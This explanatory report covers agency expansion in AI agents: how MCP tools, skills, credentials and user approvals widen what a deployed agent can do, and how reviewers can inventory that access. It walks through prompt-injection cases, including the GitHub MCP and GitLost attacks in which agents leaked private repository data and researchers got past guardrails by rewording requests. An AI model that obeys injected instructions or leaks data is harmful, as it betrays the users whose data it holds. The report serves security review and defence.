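# Agency expansion in AI agents: how added tools and permissions widen what a deployed system can do, and how to review it

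## What an agent's tools let it do, and how the set grows

An AI agent is a large language model together with the software that lets it call tools over several steps. By itself, the model takes in text and produces text. A tool is a function the agent can call to read, compute or change something outside the model. For example, one tool looks up an order in a database, another adds up a column of figures, and another sends an email. An agent's abilities depend on its tools as much as on its model, and people can change the tools without changing the model.

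Agency expansion is the growth in what a deployed agent can do through its tools and permissions. People who work in security also call it permission creep or capability creep. It can happen without an attacker or a new model, when a team connects another system, a supplier updates its software, or an administrator issues a broader access key. Through such changes, an agent that could only answer questions can gain the ability to move money within months.

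### From a model to an agent

In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how a model with no tools suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one at a time, opening the calendar, creating the ticket, and sending the email. An agent takes those steps itself. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) uses a four-part definition: an agent takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of its state between turns, makes and follows plans, and changes its surroundings by calling tools or communicating with other agents.

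A tool call involves several programs. The client, the program around the model, fetches a list of available tools and adds it to the text the model reads. Each entry gives a tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The model doesn't access resources such as a database or mailbox directly. When its output contains a request for a tool, the client sends the request to the program that runs that tool. That program does the work and returns a result, the client adds the result to the model's text, and the model produces its next step.

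The database still has to establish whose request it is, so the caller presents a credential, which is a key, token or password that identifies an account. The credential comes with permissions. A permission is anything a credential or setting allows a tool to do, even if the agent never does it. Developers usually set up tools and credentials together as an integration, which is a connection to an outside system that gives the agent one or more tools and a credential to use them.

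The dominant open standard for such connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, one plug for many devices. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate pieces of custom code. Ten applications and fifty tools could therefore need 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool has to support the standard only once. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents through MCP.

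Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list of tools a server returns to change over time and to vary with the client's credential, so that a caller with wider permissions sees more tools. The list may not vary merely from one connection to the next. Providers can label their tools, for instance as read-only or as making destructive changes. The project's blog explains that these labels are hints that may not match a tool's behaviour, and that a client must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By default, a tool with no labels is treated as able to make changes, including destructive ones.

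While an MCP server adds functions, a skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a procedure. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required instruction file and optional scripts and reference documents. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and short description. It loads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and opens the other files as needed. If the instructions direct the agent to run a script, only the script's output enters the model's context. Li and colleagues point out that the agent therefore gets a result without seeing what produced it.

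The user's request and the tool results all reach the model as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between instructions and data. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in text that the agent is meant to read as data. For example, a customer might end a complaint with a line asking for other customers' addresses. According to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, the danger depends on which tools the agent has. An agent with access to the open web is more likely to come across such text, but it can act on the text only if it has tools for actions such as sending emails or cryptocurrency. Tim Kellogg's labelling scheme, which Willison (2025) recommends in *MCP Colors*, separates these two kinds of tool. Developers mark a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs a critical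 action, then configure the agent to avoid mixing the two colours.

The usual remedy for an agent that can do too much is least privilege, a rule much older than AI agents. A program should hold only the permissions its task needs, so that a mistake or an injected instruction can do no more harm than those permissions allow. Michael Scott, the chief information security officer of the software vendor Immuta, applies the rule to agents in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He wants to know what an agent can access and why, and whether that access ends when the work is finished.

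### Permissions on a list and effective capability

To apply least privilege, someone has to know what an agent can do, and a list of its tools and permissions shows only part of that. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through the dedicated Drive tool if the user enables it, through a browser tool if the user supplies login details, or through a tool that runs code if the user supplies the access tokens that programs use. An administrator who sees no Drive tool on the list therefore can't conclude that the files are out of reach.

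Effective capability is everything the agent can do with its tools and permissions, including by combining them. It can be larger than a list of them suggests, because one general tool covers many tasks and because, as Chu observes, harm can come from a combination of actions that are each authorised. It can also be smaller, since a credential that permits deletion adds nothing until someone adds a tool that can send a delete command.

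Li and colleagues define this gap formally for skills. Let A be the set of all actions available to the agent, including operations on files, network calls, and starting other programs. Let D be the smaller set of actions that a skill declares in its description and in the optional fields at the head of its instruction file. The skill format does not require D to be complete, nor does it require the software that runs the skill to confine it to D. The actions in A but not in D, written A \ D, therefore remain available to every installed skill. For example, if a skill declares that it extracts text from PDF files and the agent can also send email, then sending email is in A \ D, and a line in the skill's instructions is enough to call for it.

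An agent's effective capability is separate from how independently it works and how well it plans. Stein calls these three properties action space, autonomy and goal complexity. An agent's tools define its action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. Autonomy is the ability to complete tasks without outside direction, and it depends on configuration. For example, a developer can set up the same coding agent to ask before each step or to run through many steps from a single request. Goal complexity is the ability to break down and pursue high-level objectives, and it depends on the model and its memory.

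### What developers install

To measure the action space of publicly available tools, Stein searched for MCP servers on GitHub (the main public site for sharing code), the Smithery registry of MCP servers and two well-known lists, and found 73,338 candidates. After dropping duplicates and unstarred projects, Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly defined tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

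The same model then sorted each tool by its direct impact. Perception tools, such as a concert ticket search, access and read data. Reasoning tools, such as a calculator or a planning aid, analyse data or concepts. Action tools modify something outside the agent, for example by editing files, sending emails, transferring cryptocurrency or steering a drone. Stein also had the model separate narrow-purpose servers, which give access to a constrained environment such as a single company's service, from general-purpose ones, which give access to an unconstrained environment such as the web or a whole computer.

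Human experts checked samples of both labels. On direct impact, fourteen people labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model in 81% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.7. On generality, six experts agreed with the model in 72% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.3. The labels behind the figures for action tools are therefore more reliable than those behind the figures for general-purpose tools.

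To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, to monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the standard public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools built by registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools for controlling a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for web browsing. General-purpose tools overall rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved the ability to act.

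Developers kept writing many narrow connectors, while people increasingly installed a small group of broad action tools. Action tools made up 36% of all published tools but about 65% of downloads over the whole period. Perception tools made up half of published tools and less than a third of downloads. The general-purpose share of published servers stayed near 21%, while its share of downloads grew.

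The number of public tools grew about 36-fold in thirteen months, from roughly 4,888 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance is smaller, but the number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 to 1,578 over the same period. The share of new servers with signs of AI-assisted coding in their first month rose from 6% to 62%.

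Stein acknowledges that downloads are a limited measure of use. A download shows that someone installed a server, but not whether an agent ever called its tools. Adding a server to a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine counts as a download, while switching on a ready-made connector inside a chat product typically does not, so the data may mostly reflect what developers try out and underrepresent routine business use. Each installation of a server also counts as one use of every tool on it. A developer who installs a browser server for a single function adds all its other functions to the tally, which inflates the share of the kinds of tools that come in large bundles.

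Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, on 1 October 2025 for servers created before that month and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. A server that gained action tools in the summer of 2025 therefore counts as having had them from the start. If that happened often, the true share of action tools in late 2024 was lower than 27%, and the rise was larger than reported. The study is good evidence that the tools developers use have shifted from reading to acting, but it did not follow individual agents over time, so it does not measure how much any one deployment grew.

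### How one agent's set grows

An agent's set of tools grows most simply when a team adds one. Suppose a sales team has an agent that summarises calls and wants it to propose meeting dates, so the team connects a calendar. Integrations usually include more than one function, and the servers in Stein's collection have about nine tools each on average. One popular server, for Google's office suite, can also send emails and manage workspace permissions. A team that installs it for the calendar gets the other functions too, unless somebody switches them off.

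The provider can also make an upstream change, which alters a tool the team already has. MCP allows this by design, and Model Context Protocol's *Notifications* documents how developers can add, update or disable tools on a running server, with a notice sent at each change. Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that providers send this notice to clients that have subscribed to it. A tool can change what it does and keep the same name. For example, a provider could add an optional field for a recipient's address to export_report, a tool that saves a report as a file, and the tool could then email the report to anyone.

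Sometimes an agent gains access because someone broadens the credential behind a tool, while the tool stays the same. For example, an agent that reads documents in one project folder keeps getting access errors, so an administrator issues a token for the whole drive. The tool has the same name, description and code as before, but it can now open the payroll folder. With some MCP servers, a broader credential also makes new tools available. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions. Each request is now self-contained, and the tools on offer can depend on the credential sent with it.

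An agent can also inherit a credential by running under the account of whoever starts it. The same agent can open a clerk's files when the clerk starts it and the finance director's files when the director does. In the interview with Help Net Security, Scott calls excessive permissions "not uncommon", especially where agents use their users' credentials. This is the impression of a practitioner whose company sells to this market, and he gives no figures. He explains that employees collect permissions gradually, through new roles and temporary projects, and that security teams know how to look for this. But an agent may work for several employees with different permissions in the same week, so what it can access depends on who makes the request.

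A browser can do the work of many narrow tools, and so can a shell, the program through which a user types commands to a computer. If a team gives its agent a browser to check suppliers' opening hours, the agent can also use it to fill in forms, place orders and change account settings on any site where it is logged in, though the browser is still only one entry on the list of tools. Stein contrasts a browser, which can download a file the user needs or malware, with a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, whose uses and risks are plain from its purpose. A shell goes further than a browser, because an agent that can write and run code can make a tool that nobody gave it.

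A skill can expand what an agent does without confirmation. The Agent Skills format has an experimental field, allowed-tools, that lists tools "pre-approved to run". One of the format's own examples pre-approves every command of git, the program developers use to track versions of code. A team might install a skill with that line because it drafts release notes from the project's history. If the software applies the field, the agent can then also publish code to a shared repository without asking for confirmation, because publishing is also a git command. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the field when it authorises tool use, while Anthropic's development kit for building agents does not read it. In an agent built with the kit, the list has no effect, and the skill runs with whatever tools the host application grants.

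An approval can also remain in force after the thing approved has changed. Li and colleagues describe consent to a skill as persistent, meaning that one approval at installation covers all later sessions and every action the skill may call for. The approval attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its content. Suppose an accountant approves an invoice-formatting skill in March, and in June its author adds an instruction to upload a copy of each invoice to an outside address. The March approval still covers the new instruction. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025 security researchers used a doctored skill to run live ransomware, software that locks up files for payment, by relying on the permissions the skill had kept from its first approval. A skill that can write files can also affect sessions in which nobody uses it, by altering the standing instructions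 that many agents read at startup.

Connecting an agent to another agent extends what it can do, because it can delegate requests. For example, a scheduling agent has no access to personnel records, but a manager connects it to the personnel department's agent so that it can check who is on leave. If the personnel agent also answers its other questions, the scheduling agent can now obtain salaries, even though its own permissions haven't changed. In the interview with Help Net Security, Scott recommends applying least privilege at each handover, so that the next agent gets access only to what its part of the work needs, and only for that task. He warns that the employee who made the original request may not know which systems the agents used.

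Finally, a stronger model can do more with the same tools, for example by finishing a long chain of steps that its predecessor could only half complete. This is not agency expansion as defined here, because the tools and permissions stay the same, but a running system often gets a stronger model and new tools or permissions at the same time.

### A support agent over ten months

A fictional online shop shows several of these routes in one system. The shop stores each customer message as a ticket, and the customer is the ticket's author. An agent reads and answers the tickets. It starts with three tools and has seven by the tenth month.

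| Month | Tool | What the tool does | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | read_ticket | Reads a customer's ticket | The team launches the agent with it |
| 0 | search_help_pages | Searches the shop's help pages | The team launches the agent with it |
| 0 | reply_to_ticket | Sends a reply, to the ticket's author only | The team launches the agent with it |
| 2 | lookup_customer | Retrieves any customer's record | The team adds it |
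| 5 | fetch_url | Fetches any web address | The team adds it |
| 8 | payment_status | Shows the payment status of the author's own orders only, a limit that the server checks | The team adds it through an integration with the payment provider |
| 10 | issue_refund | Issues a refund | The payment provider's update adds it |

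## Why reviews miss the growth

Suppose the shop has a security reviewer who must approve every tool the team wants to add. In ten months she gets three requests, for lookup_customer, fetch_url and payment_status. Each tool has an obvious use in customer support, and she approves all three. Nobody asks her about issue_refund, because the payment provider adds it in an update. She has followed the procedure every time, but an agent that could once only answer tickets can now read any customer's record, contact any web address and pay out money.

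### One request at a time

A review usually starts from a request that describes the new tool or permission. When the team asks for lookup_customer in month 2, the reviewer sees a tool that retrieves records and changes nothing. She can check that its code is sound and that support work requires customer records. The form doesn't mention the tools the agent already has for reading tickets and replying to them. Any customer can write a ticket, so a prompt injection in one could now make the agent reply with another customer's address.

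According to Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, people doing ordinary access reviews confirm that each tool has a legitimate purpose but rarely ask whether outside text could lead the agent to use several tools in a row and leak data. Snyk calls these sequences toxic flows and sells software for finding them.

Checking the sequences by hand soon becomes impractical as tools are added. At launch, the shop's agent could use its three tools in 6 orders. With seven tools there are 210 ways to use three different ones in a row, and with fifty there are 117,600. Most of these are harmless, but nobody writes them down in advance the way a programmer writes the steps of an ordinary program, because the model picks the sequence while it works.

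Each approval also becomes the baseline for the next. In month 8 the reviewer compares payment_status with an agent that already reads every customer's record, so the new tool looks like a small addition. If the team had asked for all seven tools at launch, she would have had good reason to ask why a program that reads strangers' messages also needs customer records, the open web and refunds. Because the decisions are made separately over ten months, nobody has to explain why the agent needs that combination.

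Later additions can also undermine the reasons for earlier approvals. When the reviewer approved lookup_customer in month 2, the agent could send text only to a ticket's author, and the ticket system kept a copy. In month 5, fetch_url gave the agent a way to send text to any website, because a site's operator receives whatever the agent writes in the URL. Nobody reviewed the lookup_customer approval again.

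The access that reviewers treat as an agent's baseline was sometimes meant to be temporary. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an executive at JumpCloud, which sells identity-management software, describes how this happens. A team wants to prove that an agent is useful, so it grants access through an existing service account or key. The pilot becomes a production system, the original token stays active, and new tasks bring broader permissions. A reviewer who first sees the agent at that stage may never learn that the team granted the original access for a trial.

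### Descriptions and owners

A reviewer who has no time to read a tool's code relies on its name, description and labels. None of these limits what the tool does, just as a skill's declared actions don't limit the skill. At the shop, the reviewer can read in the description of payment_status that the server checks whose orders it shows. She can't see the code for that check, and the provider can change it the day after she approves the tool.

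Attackers can also exploit tool descriptions. Chu warns of malicious MCP servers that hide in them instructions to the model. Such a server looks the same to the agent as a legitimate one.

Even when the descriptions are accurate, there may be no one person who has all the facts. At the shop, the support team runs the agent, another team is responsible for customer records, finance issues the payment key, and an outside company maintains the payment tools. Snyk points out that different teams and vendors administer the systems an agent connects to, and that there is usually no central place to apply one policy to all of them. The team responsible for customer records may approve their use for answering tickets without knowing that the agent will later get web access.

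The security department may not have all the relevant information either. In the interview with Help Net Security, Scott explains that he can assess risk and put controls in place, but may not know whether a dataset is appropriate for a particular business task. The data's owners often do. He adds that a log may show that a service account opened sensitive data without showing who authorised it or why. A reviewer working from such a log can see what the agent did but can't tell whether anyone intended it.

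### Outside the staff access review

Companies usually adjust employees' access when they join, change roles or leave. These procedures depend on every account belonging to a person with a manager and a job. According to ITPro, someone may create an agent inside an online service, where it inherits its creator's permissions and remains active after that person changes position. A reviewer working through the staff list can correct the employee's own access but won't find the agent there.

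JumpCloud surveyed 800 IT leaders in the UK and US. Non-human identities (accounts that software uses) outnumbered employees in 83% of their organisations, and only 21% had controls to govern them. A quarter required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. JumpCloud sells such controls, and its executive doesn't explain how the company chose the respondents or worded the questions. Non-human identities also include ordinary service accounts, so the first two figures don't measure how many agents go unreviewed.

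Some companies have a separate review process for agents. Scott says that at Immuta, an agent built by an employee must pass a review before it is published, and new integrations also need approval. This means someone keeps track of the agents, but a review of each new integration can still miss what it makes possible in combination with the others.

### Approval by habit

Many products leave part of the review to the user, who approves the agent's actions as it works. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude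 presented for approval, so they object far more often when they can see a whole course of action.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for harmless commands, which a careful person would also approve. To measure attention directly, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

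The testers may have been less careful than developers at work because none of their own code was at stake, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate, because people who click through prompts quickly may also reach fifty prompts sooner, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. The company published the study in support of its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, even if the testers had blocked dangerous commands at a much higher rate, most would have gotten through.

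Users also turn single approvals into standing permissions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. About 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A security team that approves Claude Code on the understanding that developers confirm each command won't notice when they stop doing so unless it also collects their settings.

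Users fully auto-approved more sessions as they gained experience with Claude Code, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users did so in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users didn't intervene much more often to compensate for their higher rate. The data cover all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to the study's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets the rise as steadily growing trust, but adds that some users may have been changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

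These figures all concern people approving an agent's actions or plans, not reviewers deciding on a new integration. A reviewer who gets one request a month may well be more attentive than a developer who gets dozens of prompts a day, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests this. The data are good evidence that prompts during the work won't reliably catch what a tool review missed, but weaker evidence that reviewers approve new tools out of habit.

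### The GitHub connector, 2025

Security researchers have published two demonstrations in which every part of a system had a legitimate purpose, but the combination leaked private data. Both took place on GitHub, where each project has a repository that its owner can make public or private. Anyone can open issues (bug reports or requests) on a public repository and read its pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

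Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) begins with a user who connects GitHub's official MCP server to Anthropic's Claude Desktop. The user has approved a widely used connector from a reputable supplier. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server can open private repositories because it uses the user's own account. Its functions include reading issues and files and opening pull requests, all ordinary work for a coding assistant.

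The researchers set up a public repository and several private ones. They placed an issue with malicious instructions in the public repository and then, acting as the user, asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. This included details of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

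The attack didn't need a malicious tool or a flaw in the server's code, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server alone. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion, with no measurement. Anthropic's later figures for Claude Code make the claim more plausible.

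A reviewer of this connector would have seen a trustworthy supplier and a list of useful functions. To notice the danger, she would have needed to know that one credential covered both public and private repositories, that strangers could write text the agent would read, and that the agent could publish where those strangers could see it. The credential's settings show its scope, but the rest depends on which repositories the user owns. If the user had only private repositories when installing the connector, strangers would have had no public issue list to write in. Making one repository public would have changed that, even though the connector and its credential stayed the same.

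### GitHub Agentic Workflows, 2026

In February 2026 GitHub released Agentic Workflows, which lets teams write plain-language instructions for an agent to carry out when something happens in a repository. In *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and warns against trusting agents by default, especially when they handle untrusted text. According to GitHub's documentation, workflows have read-only permissions by default, and a separate mechanism called "safe outputs" handles write operations, including comments.

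In July 2026, *GitLost* showed that a workflow could leak private files despite these precautions. Levi, who wrote it, works for Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and text, posted a comment in response, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi's team wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent fetched a README, the file that introduces a project, from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails prevented this at first, but the team got past them by trying different wordings.

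Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma attacked its own repositories, and attributes the leak to an over-permissioned workflow as well as the weak guardrail. Agents can't access other repositories by default, and according to GitHub's documentation, a team must supply a personal access token that covers them. The attack also needed a trigger. In the test, an automation assigned the issue to the agent, though Levi reports that other triggers worked too. The case shows what a plausible configuration allows, but not how many organisations use one like it.

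Each setting has a sensible reason. An agent that answers issues has to read them and post comments, and access to related repositories helps it give better answers. Anyone checking the workflow would see read access and permission to comment, which both look cautious. Read-only access prevents the agent from changing code, but the agent can still publish that code in a public comment. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from. To see that mismatch, a reviewer would have needed to compare the token's scope with who can open an issue in the public repository and who can read the reply.

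Other agents have this combination too. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents in automated software pipelines, explains that these agents have to read text from outside contributors while holding a token for the repository and posting comments that all contributors can see. The paper uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

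### Phone apps as a precedent

Phone apps raised similar problems earlier. An Android app lists the permissions it wants in a file called a manifest, and a new version can list more. Until 2015, users accepted the whole list when they installed an app. Android then began to ask about sensitive permissions while the app was running, but it grouped related permissions. An app with permission to read a user's contacts could gain permission to change them through an update, without asking again, because both permissions belonged to the same group. As with agents, the user's earlier approval became the baseline for the new permission.

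Android apps are more constrained than AI agents in three ways. Android blocks an app from using any protected function that its manifest omits, whereas an MCP tool's description doesn't limit what the tool can do. Android also keeps each app's private files separate from those of other apps, while an agent combines the results of all its tools in one stream of text. Finally, an app's programmers decide in advance what it will do with the user's contacts, and a stranger can't normally give the app a new task by sending the user a message, as they might with an agent.

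### An old problem or a new one

Specialists in access management will recognise much of this. In ITPro, the JumpCloud executive treats the misuse of inherited and delegated permissions as a long-standing weakness that now has larger consequences. He recommends the familiar remedies of giving every agent a named owner and its own identity, and setting an expiry date for its access.

The two GitHub cases support him. If either agent's credential had covered only the public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to leak. Invariant Labs recommends limiting agents to the repositories they need, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports similar advice from Noma. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that narrows which repositories an agent sees, though it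 can't grant access beyond what the token allows.

Scott disagrees, and calls the growth of agents' privileges "a different problem" from the growth of people's privileges. He argues that agents can accomplish a task in ways nobody anticipated when granting the permissions, and that they may create other agents to do part of the work. He therefore thinks an agent should have fewer privileges than the person using it, even when that person is authorised to see the data.

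A developer may need access to both the private code and the public issue list, so a reviewer who considers each permission separately will find good reasons for both. Giving a human both permissions is tolerable because an employee is unlikely to publish private files when a stranger asks for them in a bug report. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), argues that a private repository was only ever an organisational boundary. It held as long as everyone who read the code was a human employee.

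Access management prevents dangerous combinations through separation of duties. For example, a company doesn't let the clerk who registers new suppliers also approve payments to them. But the company has to identify the dangerous pair in advance, which is much harder when an agent has dozens of general tools and chooses the order in which to use them. Invariant Labs proposes a rule based on what the agent has already done. Once the agent has used one repository, it can't open another in the same session. This blocks the leak but still lets the agent work on either repository.

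There is still little evidence that agents pose a different kind of problem, and it consists of practitioners' opinions and staged attacks, mostly from companies that sell security products. Access accumulates in largely the same ways as before, and many of the same remedies apply. But agents change the standard for deciding that access is excessive. A conventional reviewer at the shop would ask whether support work requires customer records and whether it requires replying to customers. It requires both, so the reviewer would approve the combination. A human clerk handles that combination safely every day, but a customer's ticket could get an agent to use it against the shop.

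## Listing everything the agent can reach today

By month 8 the shop's reviewer has approved three requests, but she has no record of the agent as a whole. She needs an inventory, a dated list of every tool the agent can call now, with the data, credentials and outside systems behind each one. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft advises companies to inventory their agents' identities within 30 to 90 days, before expanding what they have deployed.

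The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, uses a hypothetical case to show why permissions need review after launch. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.

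### Starting from a live session

To list the tools an agent has today, the reviewer starts it with its production settings and account, then saves the tool list that the client includes in the model's input. A design document describes the agent the team planned to build, which may not match the current one. Asking the agent what it can do is also less reliable, because the model may leave out a tool or describe one it doesn't have.

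A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server's tools can vary with the credential, so a list from one session may be incomplete. The reviewer saves a list for each account the agent runs under and records which server each tool comes from. The draft MCP specification expects tool names to be unique only within one server, so two servers could both offer a tool called "search", one for the web and one for the staff directory.

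Some of what the agent can reach won't appear on the saved list. A skill's scripts can run programs without being tools themselves, and a credential can permit actions that no tool performs yet. So the reviewer also lists the installed skills, any other agents this one can call, and every key and account available to its software. She looks for keys both in the agent's settings and in the systems that issue them, since the team may have forgotten some.

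She then compares the result with what the company has approved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, checking it periodically against the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. They also recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions. If a tool appears in the live session but not on that list, someone has to explain how it got there.

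### What to record for each tool

The first entry is the tool's effect, meaning whether it reads, computes or changes something. The reviewer bases this on everything the tool can do, even if the team installed it for only one purpose. Listing fetch_url only as "read" would be wrong, because it can also send text out.

The reviewer next lists the data the tool touches and the destinations it can write to. An entry like "customer database" is too vague, because she needs to know which fields the tool returns and whose records it covers. Destinations include people, websites, and any file or comment that others can open. For each destination, she notes who can see what arrives there.

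She copies the credential's scopes, the named permissions attached to it, from the system that issued it. She includes scopes that no current tool uses, because a provider could later add a tool that uses them. She also notes whether the outside system checks permissions on every call. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent that sorts support tickets relies on permission decisions saved at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can then use account-management functions that should have required a new permission check.

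The inventory should have a separate entry for whether someone can undo each effect. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, then couldn't undo the removal. The inventory should also state who can undo each action, because the agent that took it may not be able to.

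The remaining entries are the provider and version, a named owner, and the date of last use. The owner can explain why the agent needs the tool and responds if something goes wrong. The reviewer takes the date of last use from logs and later uses it to help decide which access to withdraw.

### Whose identity the agent uses

The same tool can reach different data depending on the account it uses, so the inventory has to show whether the agent acts as itself, as one of its users, or through an account shared by several programs. Microsoft warns that teams consistently fail to settle this, and that the problem becomes apparent during an incident, when investigators need to know which role the agent acted under.

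A dedicated identity is an account that belongs to one agent. Microsoft recommends creating one for every agent, with a named owner and a written statement of what the agent may do and why. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that each agent should have its own cryptographic keys or certificates, so that other systems can verify which agent is calling. A dedicated identity makes the inventory simpler because the agent has the same permissions whoever starts it.

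However, those permissions have to cover the needs of everyone the agent serves. This can create what the agencies call a "confused deputy", where a person with little access gets a more privileged agent to do something for them. For example, if a personnel agent's account can read every salary, a clerk could ask it for the finance director's. The inventory should record whether each tool checks the rights of the person asking. At the shop, payment_status shows a customer only their own orders, but lookup_customer has no such check.

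If the agent runs under a user's account instead, it normally can't open anything the user couldn't. But the reviewer needs a separate list for each group of users, or at least one for the user with the widest access. A list goes out of date whenever a user it covers changes jobs. Logs may also attribute the agent's actions to the user whose account it runs under.

A shared service account is even harder to describe, because its permissions cover the needs of every program that uses it. According to Microsoft, sharing secrets between agents erases accountability and makes access slow to revoke. If one agent misbehaves, the company can't cancel the shared key without also stopping the others.

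Some systems combine a dedicated identity with delegation, so that the agent signs in as itself and also identifies the user who gave it the task. The inventory then lists both identities. Microsoft recommends that logs also record both, along with the role, the resource and the action taken.

Official standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to handle delegation, how access policies should adapt when an agent gains new tools, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. Microsoft's answer to the last question is to keep the identity stable and make the extra permissions temporary. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports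 more than 600 formal responses, and Galluzzo is due to discuss NIST's next steps on 10 November 2026.

Microsoft and the agencies both recommend giving agents dedicated identities, and companies can follow that advice for now. Their documents support it with reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, but don't measure whether companies that use dedicated identities have fewer incidents.

### Why declarations are not enough

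Filling in the inventory from what providers declare about their tools would save time. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), a study of tools whose descriptions don't match their code, recommends that developers disclose extra functions, data flows to outside systems, and any changes a tool makes. The inventory needs these facts, but MCP's existing labels cover only some of them. Open proposals described by Model Context Protocol would add labels to help a client identify tools that read private data, take in untrusted content or can send data out. Like the existing labels, the new ones would be only hints.

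Skills show how incomplete declarations can be. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings from two public skill marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, between 28 July and 25 August 2026. A language model read every file in each skill and recorded the abilities it found evidence for. The researchers also had an agent run all but three of the skills in an isolated sandbox and recorded what happened.

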